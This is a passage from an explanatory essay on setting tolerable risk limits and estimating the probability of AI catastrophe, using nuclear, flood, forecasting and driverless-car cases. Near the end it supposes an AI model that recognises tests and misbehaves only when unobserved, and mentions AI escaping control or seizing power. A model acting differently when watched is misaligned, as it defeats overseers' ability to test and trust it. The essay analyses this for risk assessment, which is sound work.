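where *p*\* is the flood probability that remains.

Suppose a flood would cost 10 billion guilders and now has a 1 in 250 chance each year. Each extra metre of dike costs 40 million guilders and makes a flood about 13 times less likely (α = 2.6), and the discount rate is 4%. The best choice is to add 1.6 metres, which leaves a yearly flood risk of about 1 in 16,000. If the loss were ten times larger, the tolerable probability would be ten times smaller, but reaching it would take only another 90 centimetres, for about 35 million guilders.

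This limit has a justification, unlike the limits that regulators copied from one another. But it requires putting a price on each death, and it does not account for whether the people who pay for the dike are the people it protects. The Dutch government eventually adopted a standard of 1 in 10,000 for the central provinces.

In this example, guarding against even greater losses is cheap because each extra metre of dike reduces the probability of a flood by a known factor. AI developers don't know by what factor their safeguards reduce the probability of a catastrophe. If the loss is infinite, as some people argue it is for extinction, no dike is high enough, because any remaining chance of a flood still gives an infinite expected loss.

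### If the accident killed everyone

HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people can be extended in inverse proportion to the death of all 8 billion people alive:

$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{8 \times 10^{9}} = \frac{1}{8 \times 10^{11}}$$

The result is 1 in 800 billion a year, an extrapolation that HSE has never proposed. HSE warns that its own figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

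This limit is less absurd than it looks. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. Under a rule like the NRC's, new technology could add no more than a thousandth to that risk, or 1 in 100 billion a year. But nobody could show that a technology met either limit, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far greater than the risk itself.

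HSE's guidance also supports a very different answer, because it limits the risk of death for individual members of the public to 1 in 10,000 per year. In an event that kills everyone, each person's chance of dying equals the chance of the event, so this limit would allow a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction, or about 1% per century.

Physicists faced this problem before starting the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in 2000. Some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the Earth into strange matter. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. From this, one group calculated that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year run was below 1 in 50 million, and called the limit safe.

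Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's population at the time and got up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent argued that to be consistent with existing radiation policy, the risk would have to be no higher than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, even if future generations were given no weight.

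These figures are upper limits, as Kent stressed, and the true risk may well have been zero. The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that killer strangelets could not form. Kent's stronger criticism is of the procedure: the physicists had no agreed standard, so they calculated a number first and then declared it small enough. Kent wanted society to settle the acceptable risk well before any such experiment, with the help of experts who had no stake in it.

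In an earlier case, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent could find no calculation to support this figure. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made it up.

The table extends each rule to an event that kills everyone. Only Kent's figure was meant for this purpose.

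| Rule | Highest tolerable chance per year |
|---|---|
| HSE's limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| NRC goal for early deaths near a reactor | 1 in 2 million |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, in inverse proportion | 1 in 800 billion |
| Kent's figure, from radiation policy | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Dutch nuclear rule | about 1 in 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The strictest limit is more than a billion billion times lower than the most lenient. All these rules came from regulators dealing with local accidents, where the choice between limiting individual risk and limiting the size of accidents makes much less difference, so a limit for extinction needs its own argument. HSE accepts that some consequences may be too extreme to risk, however unlikely, but does not say which.

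### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers could adopt a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might promise that releasing a model will not raise the yearly chance of a terrorist attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. Most developers use capability thresholds instead. They might add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

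Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. These thresholds concern harm directly, whereas a worrying capability may turn out to be harmless. Companies can also use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. And a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to justify whatever risk it later finds.

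The main argument against limits on risk is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure. It is also unclear how much of the harm done with a general-purpose technology is its developer's responsibility. Setting a limit also requires someone to weigh deaths against scientific progress, though companies already do this implicitly whenever they release a model.

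They advise companies to use both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk is tolerable. It would then model how an AI system could contribute to a disaster and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, which the company would mainly rely on for everyday decisions. For now, they say, risk estimates should inform those decisions but not determine them.

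Using a capability threshold to limit risk resembles the NRC's use of core damage as a stand-in for deaths. But nuclear engineers understand fairly well how a damaged core leads to a release of radiation, whereas the step from a model's test scores to a number of deaths depends largely on expert judgement. A capability threshold can therefore look much firmer than the estimate behind it. Deriving the threshold from a stated limit is still an improvement, because outsiders can then see which assumption to dispute.

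Companies would also have to say what their limit covers. US regulators once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), each at 30 in a million. In 2016 they replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI company with a separate limit for each danger could meet every limit while its total risk grew with each danger added. Separate limits for each model or each company could cause the same problem.

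### What developers have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by then. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with better internal practices than its documents suggest would score too low.

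None of the companies stated a probability, though some gave a severity. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A severity without a probability is an incomplete limit; HSE's limit for 50 deaths also specifies a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for the risk of misaligned AI, saying its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory.

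In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that capability thresholds were still the usual practice across the industry.

Many developers also measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. European transport regulators use a similar idea when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. The method works when the baseline is fixed. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use different baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The last two get more dangerous as AI improves, so total risk can rise substantially even if each step looks small. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from those already available, ten releases multiply the risk by about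 2.6.

Judging a company's risk by how much it adds to the total can weaken safeguards. A policy that Anthropic has since replaced allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's framework has a comparable clause. The reasoning is sound for one company taken alone, but if every company follows it, safeguards across the industry can fall to the level of the least careful company.

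Koessler and colleagues still favour using marginal risk where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cybercrime, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a new danger, such as an AI that escapes human control, the natural baseline is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk. A fixed baseline, such as the state of the world in a particular year, would prevent most of the drift.

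### People who did not choose the risk

No threshold answers the objection that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. A skier chooses to ski, and a construction worker gets paid. HSE makes some allowance for this by setting a limit for the public that is ten times stricter than the one for workers. It also concedes that not everybody would agree to have a tolerable risk imposed on them.

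A strict requirement of consent would rule out driving, since pedestrians haven't consented to traffic. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker condition, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive too.

Canvey Island came reasonably close to meeting Hansson's condition. The residents had a vote, Parliament discussed their case, and a family that disliked the decision could in principle move away. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI could harm people in countries that have no say over the developer and get little of the benefit. Those people would have nowhere to move to, and future generations would have no say either.

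Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits for AI, since companies profit from risks that fall on others. Regulators are surely a better choice than the companies, but a national regulator answers only to its own citizens. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise the concern that even the experts who estimate the risk may not share the values of the people exposed to it.

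Lack of consent matters more as the risk grows. Strangers impose one-in-a-billion risks on one another all the time, and a society in which anyone could veto them couldn't function. A developer that puts the chance of extinction at several per cent can't defend its risk as part of this exchange, because nobody else imposes a comparable risk in return.

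## Base rates and the choice of a reference class

A limit on risk is of little use without an estimate to compare with it. Actuaries start where they can from a base rate, which is how often an event occurred in a set of past cases called the reference class. If 12 out of 4,000 comparable ships sank last year, the base rate is 3 in 1,000.

Choosing comparable cases is hard because every case belongs to many classes, and the classes usually have different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn gave an early example in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Neither rate is enough to decide whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should move there. Records of English people with tuberculosis who lived in Madeira would help, but there may be very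 few such records.

Insurers have the same trouble. Suppose one has to price cover for a 45-year-old chemical plant with an unusual design:

| Reference class | Plant-years on record | Serious accidents | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chemical plants | 200,000 | 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Plants over 40 years old | 9,000 | 30 | 1 in 300 |
| Plants of this design | 150 | 0 | 0 |

Plants of the same design are the closest match, but 150 plant-years is far too short a record for estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000. Actuaries usually compromise by combining it with a larger record from less similar plants, using formulas to decide how much weight the 150 plant-years deserve. Judging whether age matters more than design requires some knowledge of why plants explode, which these formulas don't provide.

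### Adjusting the base rate

Suppose the insurer settles on 1 in 1,000, and then an inspector finds corrosion in a pressure valve. In the past, inspectors found such corrosion at 40% of the plants that had an accident within a year and at 2% of the plants that didn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives the new odds of an accident *A* after evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)} \times \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \text{not }A)}$$

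The odds of an accident start at 1 to 999. Corrosion is 20 times as common at plants that go on to have an accident as at plants that don't, so finding it raises the odds to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. People who forget the base rate tend to answer 40%, which is far too high. If the insurer had started from the base rate of 1 in 300 for old plants, finding corrosion would have raised the estimate to about 6%.

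Strong enough evidence eventually outweighs a poorly chosen base rate. But nobody has figures for how likely the warning signs of an AI catastrophe are to appear when one is coming and when one isn't, so estimates of the risk depend much more on the choice of reference class than they would with those figures.

### Classes for an AI catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected base rates for disasters caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that outperforms people in all areas. He did so because forecasting research has found that forecasters who start from past cases and then adjust tend to do better than those who reason only from the details of the case at hand. The table gives the weighted average for each reference class over 50 years.

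| Reference class | What the rate measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI incidents so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

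The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Depending on how one combines the classes, Freitas-Groff gets a chance of extinction by 2070 of anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. (The rates describe the 50 years after such an AI arrives, so a figure for 2070 also assumes that it arrives soon.)

Freitas-Groff gives most weight to the class of newly dominant species, but the rate in that class varies widely with which species are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans reached them. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have never wiped out a species, so the average per ape species is about 6%. Averaged over the 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. Averaging this way is hard to defend, because it treats a superhuman AI as no more likely to resemble humans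 than gibbons. On the other hand, people may be able to design AGI to be safe, and large animals had no such control over humans.

The figure for inventions has a different weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, so the figure comes almost entirely from the formula Freitas-Groff used to turn zero extinctions into a rate.

Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of humanity's resources AGI would come to control, using reference classes such as the share of the economy that governments spend. The estimates range from 5% to 60%. These are shares of resources, so they can't be read as the chance of a takeover.

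Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Both points are true, but the remaining range is too wide for most purposes. Suppose two people agree that the evidence multiplies the odds of extinction by 20, as the corrosion did for the accident. If one starts from 1 in 10,000 and the other from 1 in 6, the first ends up at 0.2% and the second at 80%.

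### Counting past catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, counted disasters of any cause that killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade. He drew them from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 11 since 1500, or about 2% a year, and all of them were wars, famines or epidemics.

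Among these events, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would therefore have about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or 5% over 25 years. The pattern can't extend to events that kill everyone, because it would give a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction each year, or about 60 expected extinctions over humanity's 300,000 years.

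The base rate also depends on the period chosen. Using a lower threshold of 0.1% of humanity killed, Steinhardt found 16 famines, major wars and epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century and only three in the second. Better farming may have reduced famine permanently, but the decline in wars may not last. Older records are also incomplete, which makes the distant past look safer than it was.

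Steinhardt then asked what the causes of past catastrophes had in common. Technology alone doesn't raise the rate much, since people have invented many things and none directly caused a disaster of this size. The worst catastrophes came from things that copy themselves and spread among victims with no defences, such as new diseases, and from organised groups of people seeking land or power. AI systems can copy themselves and could learn to coordinate in large groups, so Steinhardt expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5%. The count of past catastrophes supports only the 5%, and the other two-thirds of the total is Steinhardt's personal judgement.

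### Whether the base rate of extinction is zero

A Bayesian can't start from an extinction probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero. Even the sight of an approaching asteroid couldn't raise the estimate. This is a problem for some sceptics' argument that estimates should start at zero because humanity has never gone extinct and the base rate is therefore zero.

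The figure of zero extinctions depends on the reference class, because it counts only the years our own species has existed. For all species in the fossil record, Steinhardt gives a rate of about one extinction per species per million years. If the class is human species, all but ours have died out, including Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*.

There is also a selection effect. As Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains in setting out an argument by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, survivors will find a record without extinction however common extinction is. (Thomas thinks people make too much of this.)

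The sceptics are right that humanity's 300,000-year record of survival is evidence about dangers that were present throughout it, such as asteroids and volcanoes. But superhuman AI was not present in any of those years, so the record contains no trials from which to estimate how often it would cause extinction.

### The case against using these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed argument that governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they claim that nobody can justify the particular numbers, and that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. They don't object in principle to giving a probability for a unique event. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's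 own judgement.

Past cases are a good guide to coin tosses and a fairly good guide to car accidents, where changing the reference class might change the estimate by 20%. They work less well in politics, though Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, defends using them even there. For example, no country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation and a withdrawal from an international agreement, and both have happened often. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI is much further from anything on record. They argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is too strong for animal extinctions, which are some evidence about what happens to species that meet a more capable one. But they don't yield a number,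 as the gap between 50% and 0.1% in Freitas-Groff's figures shows.

A good theory can replace past cases in estimating a risk, as it does for asteroid impacts. Nobody has recorded an impact that threatened civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. Larger impacts are rarer in a regular way, so scientists can estimate the frequency of sizes they have never seen. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide, which gives them a rate for such impacts.

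Freitas-Groff tried something similar for AI by fitting curves to the AI incidents so far and extending them to 8 billion deaths, but called the result tenuous and the fit poor. Large asteroids differ from small ones mainly in energy, whereas an AI takeover is not simply a larger version of a chatbot giving bad medical advice, and no known law connects the frequencies of the two. Some researchers split an AI catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, but most of those estimates are also judgements.

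That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and the rest "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. They spent months trying to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

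| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is only eight times the superforecasters' median, but the experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Few people changed their minds, and their written explanations contained speculation rather than quantitative models. Estimates also depended on how the question was asked. When the organisers surveyed the public, changing the wording and the examples lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

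### Whether track records can help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when the explanations behind a forecast are weak, the forecaster's past accuracy isn't a good reason to trust it either, because a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the better forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It would need about a trillion under the Brier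 score, which uses the squared error. For a forecaster who never goes below ε, these numbers grow as 1/ε<sup>4</sup> and 1/ε<sup>6</sup>.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, and one may get an easier set. If both answer the same questions, that difference disappears, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none happens is about 5%, so if a forecaster gives those odds and none happens, that is evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. But a forecaster who did well on 300 rare floods and election upsets might still be badly wrong about AI, because those events may be the wrong reference class for judging the forecaster.

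Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who go into AI research tend to believe that AI will change the world, and worry about extinction may draw people into forecasting. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that under the logarithmic score, the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is infinite, so anyone unsure should lean high. This last point is weaker, because leaning high is often correct. For example, someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should answer about 0.5%.

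### How the forecasts have moved

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

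This weakens the superforecasters' low estimate for extinction somewhat, because part of it reflected doubt that AI would become very powerful. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate more than quadrupled. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much existential risk they saw.

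The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over nine months, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the median expert's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, the medians for a catastrophe of that size were 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters. The panels and questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that experts' estimates of catastrophe have risen along with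 their expectations of AI.

Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They mostly expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, both of which have many precedents.

Estimates of the probability of extinction still depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave about 50% in answer to a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), though people who attend such events are hardly typical. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*,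 mentions individual researchers whose estimates are 50% and 70%.

Estimates from language models agree most closely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's question to 241 models, and nine in ten of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that these estimates probably derive from published human ones, so their agreement adds little evidence.

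### Deciding without a reliable probability

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that policymakers who refuse to estimate a probability still rely on one implicitly. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The rule would reduce expected losses by more than it costs if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 1%. A government that understands this and still rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never states a number. A commentary in Lawfare similarly argues that policymakers shouldn't ignore the experts' figure just because it is a best guess under great uncertainty.

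Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class. Their principle about freedom can also be used to argue against their position, since the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it.

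Without data, an estimate of the risk depends mostly on argument, so people should treat it as tentative and not take the lack of data as evidence that the risk is high. Forecasters can at least specify what they are estimating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that two estimates may differ only because they assume different safeguards or time horizons. This matters more for AI than for asteroids, which arrive at the same rate whatever governments do. For example, if an estimate of a 3% chance of extinction already assumes strict regulation, it is not a reason to oppose regulation.

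How precise the estimate must be depends on the decision. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. HSE's limit for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, falls between the two, so a regulator who applied it to extinction would have to decide which group to believe. Both estimates far exceed the American goal for early deaths near a reactor, 1 in 2 million a year. A regulator who applied that goal could ignore the dispute between the groups, unless even the superforecasters had exaggerated the risk a hundredfold, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is possible.

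## What a record without disasters shows

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A base rate calculated from those 81 years is zero, though hardly anyone thinks the risk is zero. Statisticians have several ways to get a more sensible estimate from a record with no events.

### Three estimates from zero events

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a long clean record requires a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that gives the record less than a 5% chance, so the largest value left satisfies

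$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. For 81 years it gives an upper bound of 3.7% a year. If the risk were any higher, 81 years without a disaster would have been less than 5% likely. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 3.7%, because calculating that chance requires some prior opinion about *p*.

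People who want a single best estimate do need a prior opinion. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *n* clean years, the average value of *p* is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, which leads to 0.5/(*n* + 1).

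| Method | Formula | Yearly risk after 81 clean years | Chance of another 81 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/*n* | 3.7% | 5% |
| Laplace | 1/(*n* + 2) | 1.2% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 0.6% | 71% |

Laplace's estimate is twice Jeffreys's only because they start from different priors, and the record is too short to show which is better. It is too short even to rule out fairly large risks. If the risk of a disaster were 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 44%.

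All three calculations also assume the risk stayed constant, although for the first four of those years only one country had nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists changing technologies, policies and alliances among the reasons the overall risk is so uncertain. It suggests analysts may help more by answering narrower questions, such as whether the communications that control the weapons work as intended.

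### How much testing is enough

Engineers can sometimes create a record by testing. But under the rule of three, supporting the aircraft standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing on one unit.

Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

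Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers fixed the first bug and 0.08% after they fixed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

Further testing improves reliability more slowly because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They found that nearly twelve times as much testing of a military control program increased its average time between failures less than fourfold.

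For someone with no prior opinion about a system's reliability, *t* hours without a failure give even odds that the system will run for another *t* hours. A test of 1,000 hours without a failure therefore gives even odds for the next 1,000. Anyone who concludes from that test that the system will probably run for a million hours must have believed it almost as firmly before the test. That belief could come from a good theory of how the system works, but nobody has such a theory for neural networks.

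AI developers can collect operating hours much faster than aircraft makers. A million copies of a model running in parallel would log 3 billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests are now limited by how accurate the simulation is and whether the program that marks the answers can recognise a failure.

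### The record of driverless cars

American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the rule of three to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone.

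Ten years later, the driverless-taxi company Waymo has almost covered the shorter distance. Its cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. These are Waymo's own figures, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026).

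Injury crashes are common enough to compare directly, but deaths are too rare, since human drivers would have caused only about three over 271 million miles. A single death in a Waymo crash would raise the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the human rate from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it could drive the extra miles within a year. At that pace, the 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

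Kalra and Paddock were right that developers couldn't collect this evidence before putting the cars on the road. Waymo collected most of it by carrying passengers. That was a reasonable way to learn because one crash kills a few people at most, and the company could stop the service if the early results were bad. AI developers can't use this approach to find out whether a system would cause a societal-scale or existential catastrophe.

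### When a clean record stops applying

Strigini (2025), replying in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to one of the RAND calculation's critics, called the calculation a straightforward argument if we assume that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. The trials must also be independent, so that a million hours of operation provide a million separate chances to fail.

The American telephone network shows how these assumptions can fail. Littlewood and Strigini mention that its switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990. That day, a fault in a recent software update made the long-distance switches crash one another for about nine hours. The years of good service came from older software, and the switches did not fail independently.

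AI developers replace their models every few months, so few models build up a long record. One response is to count each release as a trial. If a company has released ten models without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next model will cause one. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same formula to methods of developing software, and warn that even this weak result probably assumes too much similarity between products. A new AI model may be able to do dangerous things that none of the previous ten could do, so their record may be weak evidence of its safety. Even a repair interrupts the record, since it can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

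A harder problem is that, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, nobody can test a program in one setting and calculate how reliable it will be in another. For ordinary software, engineers can partly solve this by drawing their test cases from real use. This may not work for a model that can recognise a test, since running more tests won't expose a model that misbehaves only when it judges that nobody is testing it. Developers can make tests more realistic, but staging a convincing opportunity to seize power is difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, currently provide "very low confidence".

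A record can seem to contain far more evidence than it does when failures are not independent. Suppose 10,000 chemical plants share faulty control software that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of making them all fail together. After 30 years they will probably have had no accident, and an analyst could count 300,000 clean plant-years. Using the rule of three, the analyst would put each plant's yearly risk below 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the true figure. But because the plants fail together, the record contains only 30 independent trials, which support an upper bound of 10% a year. Copies of an AI model also share their flaws, so a billion conversations may contain very few independent trials of an event that would make them all fail.

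### Near misses

The Three Mile Island accident involved a stuck valve and a mistake by the operators. Both had happened eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes its operators realised what had happened and stopped the leak. Anyone counting only accidents would have recorded none for 1977.

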